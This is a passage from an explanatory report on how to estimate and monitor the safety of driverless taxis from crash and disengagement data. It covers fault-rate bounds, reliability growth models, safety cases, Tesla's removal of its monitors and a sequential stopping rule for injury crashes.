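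Even when all these conditions hold, the estimate covers only the kinds of driving in the log. A conceptual fault whose trigger condition never occurs on the test routes adds nothing to the 35%. If the fleet moves from Phoenix to Denver, the chance that its next failure is new may be much higher.

### Many faults that are each very rare

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that fixing failures one by one may never make a self-driving car safe enough, because the remaining risk could be spread over a huge number of very rare situations. Statisticians call this a heavy-tailed distribution. No developer would worry about any one of these situations, but there would be so many that cars in the fleet would regularly encounter one.

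For example, two hypothetical systems both crash once per million miles at first, and after each crash the engineers repair the fault that caused it.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults at the start | 10 | 100,000 |
| Crashes caused by each fault | One per 10 million miles | One per 100 billion miles |
| Faults repaired after 10 million miles, on average | About 6 | About 10 |
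| Crash rate after 10 million miles, per million miles | 0.37 | 0.9999 |
| Crash rate after 100 million miles, per million miles | Less than 0.0001 | 0.999 |

The engineers on System B work harder than those on System A but achieve almost nothing. Their early crash record would look the same as System A's, so they can't detect their lack of progress from the crash rate alone.

Engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to distinguish the two systems if they log failures for a while without repairing them, or rerun recorded scenes on the old software. With System A, the same few failure modes soon recur, and the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind falls. With System B, nearly every failure is the first of its kind, and the estimate stays close to 100% for billions of miles.

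Koopman's argument shows that a heavy tail is possible, but how heavy it is for a given system has to be measured. One reason for optimism is that a single wrong assumption, such as that hidden space is empty, can cause failures in many different situations. Correcting it would fix all of those failures, including those in situations nobody has thought of. Waymo's crash record also limits how heavy the tail can be on the streets where it drives. Its cars were in three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles, a distance that includes whatever unusual situations they met. Rare faults therefore can't have been causing such crashes there nearly as often as human drivers do. The tail could still be heavy in places where Waymo hasn't driven.

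The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, makes this problem a formal part of vehicle development. It covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise although no part has broken, for instance because the designers overlooked a situation. The standard divides driving scenarios into four groups by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The left turn past a bus that hides a motorcycle starts out as an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes a known hazardous scenario after the safety driver takes over and the developers diagnose the fault, and a known non-hazardous one after they successfully fix it.

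Developers can work through the known hazardous scenarios one at a time, but they have to search for the unknown ones by driving and simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A long list of scenarios found and fixed is weak support for that argument, because a system with a heavy tail of rare failures would also produce a long list. A fall in the share of failures that are of a new type, on the same roads and with failures classified the same way, would be better evidence that fewer unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

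### A bound on the faults that remain

An analyst who can estimate how many faults a system started with can put an upper bound on the failure rate due to the remaining faults, without knowing how often each one causes a failure. Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound for conventional software in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*.

Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per mile, and engineers find and repair it the first time it does so. By the Poisson formula, the chance that it survives T miles without causing a failure is e^(−λT). A fault can only cause failures after that if it has survived, so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is

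λ × e^(−λT)

A fault with a high λ has almost certainly appeared and been fixed, while one with a very low λ is probably still there but does little harm. The worst fault is in between, at λ = 1/T, which is found by setting the derivative of the expression to zero. Its contribution is 1/(eT), the maximum for any single fault. The table shows this for the 3.1 million miles that Tesla reported for its driverless taxis.

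| How often the fault causes a failure | Chance that it survives 3.1 million miles | Expected contribution afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once per 100,000 miles | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Once per 1 million miles | 4.5% | One per 22 million miles |
| Once per 3.1 million miles | 37% | One per 8.4 million miles |
| Once per 10 million miles | 73% | One per 14 million miles |
| Once per 100 million miles | 97% | One per 103 million miles |

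No single fault can contribute more than the one in the middle row, so if the system had N faults at the start, together they contribute at most N/(eT). With 100 faults and 3.1 million miles, that limit is one failure per 84,000 miles.

This is much weaker than the bound from a crash-free record of the same length, which would be about one crash per million miles, because Bishop and Bloomfield's formula doesn't use the number of failures observed. In its worst case, each of the 100 faults causes one failure per 3.1 million miles on average, and about 63 of them would have caused a failure and been repaired by the end. A fleet with no failures is clearly not in that position. The formula is more useful for planning before the miles have been driven, or for a test programme that has found and repaired many faults. For example, to limit 100 faults to one failure per 5 million miles, a developer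 would need to plan for 184 million miles of driving. If better engineering halved the initial number of faults, the developer would need half as many miles.

The worst case is unlikely because real faults don't all have the same failure rate. According to Bishop and Bloomfield, if the rates are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the bound is too pessimistic by a factor of about four. In *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they obtained a less pessimistic bound by assuming that the rates follow a log-normal distribution, as earlier research had suggested.

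Bishop and Bloomfield's formula uses the number of faults to bound the same quantity that Good-Turing estimates from the log. The expected number of faults that appear exactly once in T miles is the sum of λT × e^(−λT) over all the faults, and dividing it by T gives this quantity. In the example with 22 modes, if four of those modes appeared exactly twice, a companion formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives an estimate of at least 46 or 47 modes in all. The bound for 47 modes after 1 million miles is 17 failures per million miles, a little above the Good-Turing estimate of 14.

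### What the bound assumes about repairs and roads

The derivation rests on three assumptions that hold only loosely for self-driving cars: engineers notice every failure and repair its cause immediately, removing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures, and the mix of situations stays the same.

Repairs often fail the first time. If each fault causes d failures before engineers remove it, the bound rises to Nd/(eT). With three failures per fault, the bound for 100 faults and 3.1 million miles becomes one failure per 28,000 miles. A faulty repair can also introduce a new fault. Bishop and Bloomfield show that this matters little in the long run, because the same bound applies to the new fault, with miles counted from the day it enters the software. But a developer that updates its software every few weeks keeps adding faults that have had little time to cause failures.

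A conceptual fault may also go unnoticed, as when a car turns past a bus and nobody is behind the bus. In the derivation, λ is the rate of failures that engineers notice. If a supervisor routinely takes over before roadworks, the noticed rate for a fault in handling roadworks is zero, so the fault remains through all the supervised miles and begins to cause failures when the supervisor leaves. No test miles are then relevant to that fault, so the bound allows any failure rate.

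The same applies to a new kind of road. Bishop and Bloomfield consider software with several separate modes of use and find that the bound resets each time the software enters a new mode. They saw something like this in records from a telephone exchange, whose reliability was sometimes more than ten times better than the predicted minimum. It fell after long use, apparently because the operator installed the equipment at new sites that exercised different parts of the software. A driverless fleet that expands to a snowy city similarly enters a new mode of use.

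The number of faults is the hardest input to justify. For conventional software, engineers can estimate it from the number of lines of code and experience with similar programs, but no comparable rule exists for a neural network. When Bishop and Bloomfield tested their theory, they used the number of faults that had been found, or one and a half times that number. The results mostly agreed with the bound, but estimating the number in advance is harder. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that the bound becomes invalid if more faults turn up than the analyst estimated. If the number is practically unlimited, as in Koopman's argument, Bishop and Bloomfield's analysis implies that testing and repair would leave the failure rate unchanged.

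### Forecasting from the trend in disengagements

Failures usually become rarer as a developer keeps repairing its software. *Software reliability growth models* extend this trend into the future. They assume that each failure leads to a repair, so the intervals between failures tend to lengthen. The analyst fits a curve to the past intervals and uses it to forecast the next one.

Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to the 528 disengagements that Waymo reported in California over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one, using only the data up to that point. The researchers could then compare each forecast with the actual distance. If a model is well calibrated, half of the actual distances should be shorter than its forecast median, a tenth shorter than its forecast 10th percentile, and so on.

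Most of the models failed this check because their forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers then corrected each model's forecasts for the bias in its earlier ones, which removed most of the bias and brought the models much closer together. By the end, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Waymo had reported monthly totals, so the researchers had to place the disengagements at random within each month, which makes the exact intervals partly artificial. They repeated the random placement to check how much it affected the results.

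No single model works best for every fleet. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) compared three standard growth curves on disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019, a period for which the California reports gave exact dates.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Best-fitting of the three curves | Approximate change over two years |
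| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 2.7 million | Gompertz | From one per 10,000 miles to one per 20,000 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.3 million | Gompertz | From one per 5,000 miles to one per 20,000 |
| Pony.ai | 43 | 191,000 | Weibull | From one per 100 miles to one per 10,000 |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | Musa-Okumoto | None, at one per 1,700 miles |

The apparent hundredfold improvement at Pony.ai deserves little weight. All the disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that had driven very few miles, and none of the three curves fitted the company's data well.

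The choice of curve matters most when the analyst extrapolates far beyond the data. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) gives an example in which the failure rate is inversely proportional to the miles driven raised to some power. If the power is 0.5, the system needs 4 trillion miles to reach the target. If it is 0.3, the system needs about 10^21 miles, which is 250 million times as many. A few years of disengagement data could hardly show which power is right, and there is no reason to expect the power to stay the same.

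Analysts also can't simply treat a trend in disengagements as a trend in crashes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which fits its own growth model to the Californian data, advises against pooling collisions with disengagements without an explicit model of severity.

### Updates that make the system worse

Zhao and colleagues reject growth models for safety decisions, even when the models' forecasts have been accurate, because the latest update may have made the car worse. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared after such an update, when the company's overall crash record was very good.

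A wrong forecast soon becomes obvious when the events are frequent. If a fleet averaged about 7,500 miles between disengagements and an update made them ten times as common, they would occur about every 750 miles, and engineers would notice within days. A wrong forecast of severe crashes takes much longer to detect. If the update raised their rate from one per 5 million miles to one per 500,000, a test fleet driving 50,000 miles a week would go about ten weeks, on average, before the first one. By then the developer might have released several more updates while the growth model still forecast improvement.

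*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) considers using a growth model to carry evidence over from earlier software versions, so that a developer doesn't have to start counting miles again after each update. It concludes that the model's forecast alone is not enough to support a claim about a new version, because reliability doesn't necessarily improve with every update.

Zhao and colleagues say that before trends could be used for safety decisions, the developer would need good evidence that every update makes dangerous failures rarer, or at least no more common. It could look for this evidence by testing each new version on a library of past failures and many simulated miles before release, and by restricting how the learned parts of the software may change. They doubt that anyone can yet show this convincingly, and it may be impossible. A library of past failures also can't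 reveal a new conceptual fault if the library doesn't include the condition that triggers it.

They see more promise in using a growth model to set the starting confidence for conservative Bayesian inference, then testing that confidence against the miles driven with the new version. This requires a disengagement log corrected for false alarms and missed dangers, and a growth model whose predictions at 99% confidence are right about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely tested growth models at such high confidence, and 528 disengagements are too few to do it well, because a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong only about five times.

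## Removing the supervisor and watching the fleet afterwards

Neither supervised miles nor simulation can rule out a fault that the fleet has never encountered, so a developer always removes the supervisor with some doubt. It can limit the harm if it is wrong by starting with a few cars in familiar conditions and deciding beforehand what would make it stop the deployment.

### The safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated place. UL 4600, a voluntary standard that Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should cover for a self-driving product but doesn't set a maximum crash rate. Koopman led the drafting. To follow the standard, a developer must state its claims, give evidence for each one and explain why the evidence is enough, and an independent reviewer must check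 the case.

For the left turn past the bus, the claim might be that the car never turns across a lane it can't see without first slowing to look. The evidence might be the simulated variations and the log search that engineers ran after the critical disengagement. An assessor could then ask whether the simulations included a cyclist behind a lorry. UL 4600 also calls for indicators that keep testing the claims after release, such as the share of blocked-view turns in which the car fails to slow. If that share rises, the claim no longer holds, and the developer finds out long before it would be clear from the number of crashes.

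A release based on a safety case could go as follows.

1. The developer writes the case for one operational design domain, such as dry streets in one district between 6 am and 10 pm.
2. It fixes the conditions for release before it sees the results. These might include an upper bound on the hazard rate after correcting for the supervisor, and a diagnosis for every critical disengagement.
3. It releases a small fleet where the supervised evidence is strongest.
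4. It writes down what will stop the fleet and who has the authority to stop it.
5. It widens one condition at a time, such as the area, the hours, the weather or the number of cars, and treats the evidence on the new condition as starting from zero.

The second step matters because a developer can nearly always find some measure on which its system looks ready. If the developer tracks 20 independent measures, and an inadequate system has a 5% chance of passing each one by luck, the system has a 64% chance of passing at least one.

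Waymo has published more about its release decisions than other operators. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb and colleagues, 2020) describes the reviews of hardware, driving behaviour and fleet operation that Waymo uses to judge whether a release creates any unreasonable risk in a particular domain. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro and colleagues, 2025) sets out Waymo's criteria for approving each new software version. These include the predicted collision risk and results from a set of staged and simulated conflicts, in which Waymo compares its system with a model of an attentive human driver.

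Outsiders can see Waymo's criteria but not the pass marks, so they can't check how close a release came to failing. The process also let through the August 2025 release that made cars drive past stopped school buses. A safety case covers the hazards its authors thought of, and an assessor can only partly make up for what they missed.

### How Tesla removed its monitors

Tesla's taxi service started with 10 to 12 cars in June 2025, according to Kothari. Profit's *Tesla under review after robotaxi seen in wrong lane* (2025) reports that the cars avoided bad weather and complex intersections and did not carry passengers under 18.

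In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that the monitors would be gone within three weeks, and Electrek reported the first sighting of a car with both front seats empty. Driverless operation began on 22 January 2026. Webtekno's *Tesla'dan Otonom Sürüşte Yeni Eşik* describes an intermediate step in which the monitors followed in other cars before Tesla withdrew them and kept only remote control.

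Tesla also limited the hours. Teslarati reports that by September the service ran from 6 am to 10 pm, although it had run until 2 am for much of the previous year. In November, Teslarati reported in *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* that the Model Y taxis were running around the clock in eight cities. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Austin in September and in Dallas on 19 November.

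Tesla began with few cars, limited places and limited hours, but it has disclosed far less about the conditions for removing the monitors. Musk announced a date without stating a condition. When NHTSA asked about the safety of the Texas service in June 2025, Tesla replied that its answers were confidential business information. The company does publish a *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), a guide for police and fire crews with sections on the operational design domain and on how the car responds to incidents. Tesla may well have an internal safety case, but nobody outside the company and the regulator can tell whether it set its conditions in advance or whether the system met them.

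The public record at the time didn't support removing the monitors. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) discussed the decision alongside the monitored cars' 14 crashes. Electrek had pointed out months earlier that there were no data on how often the monitors prevented a crash.

### Remote advice and remote driving

Driverless fleets still rely on people working in an office. At Waymo and Zoox, remote staff answer queries from the car, such as whether it may pass a stopped lorry, and the software uses their advice and continues driving. Tesla also lets its remote staff steer, brake and accelerate. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote workers at other companies typically advise the software and don't drive the cars.

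In federal crash reports, the newsletter Motorhead counts five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla taxi, three of them since the service went driverless. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control. The newsletter found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

Engadget describes two of these crashes, both with a monitor on board and no passengers. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 an operator drove into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, lists a later report of a Model Y crash that Tesla formally classed as a remote-operator collision. This crash is probably one of Motorhead's five.

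The data fields in the reports don't reliably show who was driving. Tesla marked its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five reports, and in two it didn't list the remote operator in the driver field, so only the written narratives show the person's role. Tesla withheld those narratives until recently. An analyst using only the data fields would have blamed the software for crashes that a person caused, and would have missed that the software had been unable to continue shortly before.

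Remote help can conceal failures much as a supervisor does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet's cars stop once every 1,000 miles at certain roadworks they can't get through, and a remote driver steers them past the cones. Over 2 million miles, remote drivers take over 2,000 times. If the software would have hit something in 1% of those cases without them, they have prevented 20 crashes. The fleet's record shows no crashes, and its total mileage includes the stretches that people drove.

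Unlike a supervisor in the car, a remote worker usually acts after the car has stopped, and is unlikely to see a hidden motorcycle in time to brake for it. Remote help therefore mostly conceals situations that the system can't get through, and fewer of the sudden dangers that cause severe crashes. It can also introduce errors, as when a Waymo worker wrongly answered that a school bus's signals were off.

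Faults that remote staff normally cover can reappear in many cars at once when the staff are overloaded. After the power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo explained that its cars can cross a junction with dark traffic lights but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The outage caused a surge of requests that the staff could not answer quickly, and cars waited in the road.

Operators rarely say how often their cars request remote assistance. Cruise said in 2023 that its cars did so about once every four to five miles. A useful log would record the reason for each request, the software's proposed action and the remote assistant's decision. Analysts could then replay the cases where the decision differed from the proposal, as they do with disengagements.

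### A stopping rule for injury crashes

A developer needs a rule for stopping the fleet because its staff will be tempted to explain away each crash. Suppose it would accept 1 injury crash per million miles and wants to stop the fleet if the rate is 3. The higher rate is slightly below the average of 3.77 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets the developer check the record after every mile without raising the chance of a false alarm above the level it chose.

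The test compares how likely the record is under each rate. By the Poisson formula, k crashes in M million miles are

3^k × e^(−2M)

times as likely at a rate of 3 as at a rate of 1. Taking logarithms turns this into a running score:

score = 1.10 × crashes − 2 × million miles

Each crash adds ln 3, or 1.10, to the score, and each million miles without one subtracts 2. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of error each way, it stops the fleet when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, where the record is 19 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. It accepts the lower rate when the score falls to −2.94.

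| Injury crashes so far | Stop the fleet if they happened within | Accept the lower rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.47 million miles |
| 1 | – | 2.02 million miles |
| 2 | – | 2.57 million miles |
| 3 | 176,000 miles | 3.12 million miles |
| 4 | 725,000 miles | 3.67 million miles |
| 5 | 1.27 million miles | 4.22 million miles |

Three injury crashes in 150,000 miles give a score of 3.30 − 0.30 = 3.00, so the fleet stops. A fleet with a true rate of 3 injury crashes per million miles will on average drive a little over 2 million miles, and have six or seven such crashes, before the test stops it. The test takes longest when the true rate is about 1.8 per million miles. It then needs around 4 million miles and may either stop the fleet or clear it.

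Two crashes can never trigger the alarm, even if both happen on the first day. The developer therefore needs a second rule, under which a single event can stop the fleet if it was severe or the diagnosis points to a conceptual fault. Waymo in effect applied such a rule when it restricted driving in flood-prone places on the same day that one empty car drove into a flood.

Crash-free miles also lower the score, which can delay the alarm after a bad update. After 1.25 million such miles the score is −2.5, and a new release would have to cause at least five crashes to set off the alarm instead of three. For permanent monitoring, the usual remedy is to hold the score at zero whenever it would fall below, but then a false alarm will come sooner or later. With the threshold at 2.94, a fleet with a true rate of 1 would stop by mistake about once every 25 million miles on average, while a fleet with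 a rate of 3 would stop after about 1.8 million. A fleet driving half a million miles a week would therefore have about one false alarm a year. Waymo, at 3.9 million miles a week, would have one every six or seven weeks and would need a higher threshold.

Fleet size also affects how many more people could be hurt while the developer finds out whether a crash injured somebody. If that takes a week, a fleet with a rate of 3 that drives 50,000 miles a week will probably have no more injury crashes in the meantime. A fleet of Waymo's size with the same rate would have about 12.

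Tesla's driverless record, with no injury crashes counted in 3.1 million miles, passes this test. The test would have accepted the lower rate after 1.47 million miles. Counting the hospital case that Tesla excludes and the disputed pothole case in Dallas would have delayed acceptance to 2.57 million miles at most. For the monitored cars, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports minor injuries in two crashes. Two such crashes in about 800,000 miles give a score of 0.6, almost midway between the two thresholds. When Tesla removed the monitors, its taxis had not driven far enough to show which rate was closer to the truth, even for driving with the monitors' help.

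### Crash reports since the monitors left

NHTSA released new crash data on 16 November 2026, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. The data include eight crashes involving the Cybercab, which headlines tended to group together. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* reports that four involved cars in the Austin taxi service, while the other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human driver, which Tesla reports as Level 2.

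| Cars | Place | Speed | Event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi service | Austin, car park | 5 mph | Drove into a large pothole full of water, with a monitor on board |
| Taxi service | Austin, car park exit | Stationary | Another vehicle reversed into it |
| Taxi service | Austin, in traffic | Stationary | A pickup truck hit it from behind |
| Taxi service | Austin, car park | Up to 3 mph | Drove over a concrete edge and a pavement and dropped off the kerb, with a passenger on board |
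| Supervised test | Philadelphia, highway | 53 mph | Collision with a car, outcome unknown |
| Supervised test | Austin, highway | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV, minor injury treated in hospital |
| Supervised test | Lehi, Utah, junction | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV, minor injury |
| Supervised test | Tampa, highway | Stationary | Collision with a car, damage only |

Both injuries happened with a driver supervising. This doesn't mean the supervised cars are more dangerous, because they use faster roads and Tesla hasn't published their mileage. Tesla has withheld the narratives of all four supervised crashes, so outsiders can't tell whether the drivers intervened.

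The fourth taxi crash deserves attention despite its low speed. Nobody was on the pavement when the car crossed it. If the software mistook a raised edge for a drivable surface, the fault would be conceptual, and the next such crossing could involve a pedestrian. The pothole also resembles the one in the Dallas report, so the software may judge holes in the road badly.

For the whole taxi fleet, Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors on board and 24 without, though the Cybercab in the pothole shows that the boundary isn't always clear. There were 3 driverless crashes a month from May to July, then 9 in August and 6 in September. The crash rate per mile probably fell, though the newsletter reads these counts as a deterioration. Tesla's total driverless mileage grew from 380,000 in late July to nearly 2 million by the end of September, which suggests that the rate went from around one crash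 per 50,000 miles to one per 100,000.

These figures allow a rare check on forecasts made from supervised data. The monitored cars crashed about once per 57,000 miles, a rate that would have produced 35 crashes over 2 million miles. The cars without monitors had 24 crashes over that distance. A forecaster who assumed that the monitors had been preventing half of all crashes would have predicted 70, and one who assumed 90% would have predicted 350.

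If owners catch 90% of the hazards, their non-highway driving gives an estimate of one airbag crash per 290,000 miles without a supervisor. At that rate, there would have been about 11 in 3.1 million driverless miles, but Tesla reported none. Taken at face value, this record implies that owners catch at most 64% of the hazards.

The Austin experience doesn't show that catch rates are low, because removing the supervisor wasn't the only change. The taxis also run a modified version of the software on slower streets. The monitors probably never prevented many of the slow scrapes, and the software may have improved since. But Austin does show that a forecast can be wrong by a factor of ten or more when the forecaster guesses the catch rate and the roads differ. There, the error made the system look worse than it turned out to be. On roads harder than those in the supervised data, the error could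 as easily make the system look better than it is.

Tesla's driverless mileage is growing faster than the public evidence about it. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports that Tesla's online counter stood at 3.64 million driverless miles on 25 October, up about half a million in a week. If the 10 million miles that Tesla announced on 2 December were all driverless, the fleet averaged about 1.2 million a week in between. That is possible, since the number of Tesla taxis on the Texas register rose from 970 in late October to 1,507 in mid-November, though a registered car doesn't necessarily carry riders. The latest crash counts only run to September, so outsiders can't yet apply a stopping rule to most of those miles.

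### Speeding near schools

A crash count also can't settle the petition about speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, three of them from social media, and no crashes or injuries. The agency received the petition on 23 September and opened its file on 9 October. Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026) says the file is not yet a formal investigation and that NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to accept or reject the petition.

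Even if Tesla published the speed data, supervised miles would be poor evidence here. In an owner's car, the driver can choose a profile that exceeds the speed limit and remains responsible for the speed, so the log reflects the driver's choice as well as the software. In a driverless taxi, Tesla alone decides how fast the car passes a school.

A regulator's monitoring after release is also slow. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus repair on 6 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo's fleet drives about 200 million miles in that time, so the operator has to catch most faults through its own monitoring.

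### What the law requires before the supervisor leaves

No US federal rule requires a company, before it removes the supervisor, to show that its software drives well. Manufacturers certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and airbags. NHTSA collects crash reports and can investigate defects and seek recalls, but it doesn't approve vehicles in advance.

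A Model Y meets the equipment standards as easily without a driver as with one, but the Cybercab is harder to certify. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA says that it is examining the data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to the car. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reports that a vehicle that doesn't comply needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, and that Tesla had not applied for one. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standards under which the Cybercab complies. The inquiry concerns the vehicle's equipment, so its outcome will reveal little about how the software handles hazards such as a hidden motorcycle.

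In California, the DMV requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. Tesla doesn't have the permits for driverless rides, which is why its Bay Area taxis still carry a safety driver. The draft of the April 2026 rules would have required a safety case and at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash only shows that the rate is below about 60 per million miles, which is sixteen times the human rate. Meeting the minimum therefore shows little more than that the company has done some testing, and the remaining evidence of safety has to come from the safety case.

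Texas, where most of Tesla's driverless cars operate, began requiring state authorisation in 2026, but authorisation depends largely on the company's own statements. Soha reports that the European Union limits registrations of any one driverless model to 1,500 vehicles a year, a crude form of staged release. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires the vehicles to drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver.

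### Whether to release early

The argument for releasing self-driving cars early is that human drivers will keep injuring people in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled releasing the cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver and compared this with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more over several decades in some, partly because they assumed that the cars improve faster once they are in use.

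If a system would have 1 injury crash per million miles and the people it replaces have 3.77, every million miles of delay means about 2.8 additional injury crashes. For a fleet driving 50,000 miles a week, a year's delay means about seven. This assumes that the taxis replace human driving, which isn't true of empty miles between rides or trips that people would otherwise have made by bus.

The argument assumes that the system is already safer than human drivers, which nobody knows when the decision is due. But a stopping rule limits the harm if that assumption is wrong. If the system had 10 injury crashes per million miles, the test above would stop it after roughly 350,000 miles and three or four such crashes, compared with one or two for human drivers over the same distance. If the system is safer, waiting a year would lead to seven more crashes than releasing it. This difference favours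 a small release even with fairly modest confidence that the system is safer.

The calculation doesn't favour a large fleet, because it assumes that crashes arrive one by one at a steady rate. A conceptual fault may not appear until a storm or a power failure brings every car in the city into the same situation within an hour. The stopping rule then takes effect too late, and the damage depends on how many cars are on the road. The public also shares the risk without having agreed to it. Koopman has argued that a lower average crash rate isn't enough if the new system moves risk onto pedestrians or drives in ways that would count as negligent in a person.

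A bad release can also cause the delay that its supporters want to avoid. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. Cruise's other cars stopped carrying passengers too, including on streets where they might have been safer than the human drivers who replaced them.
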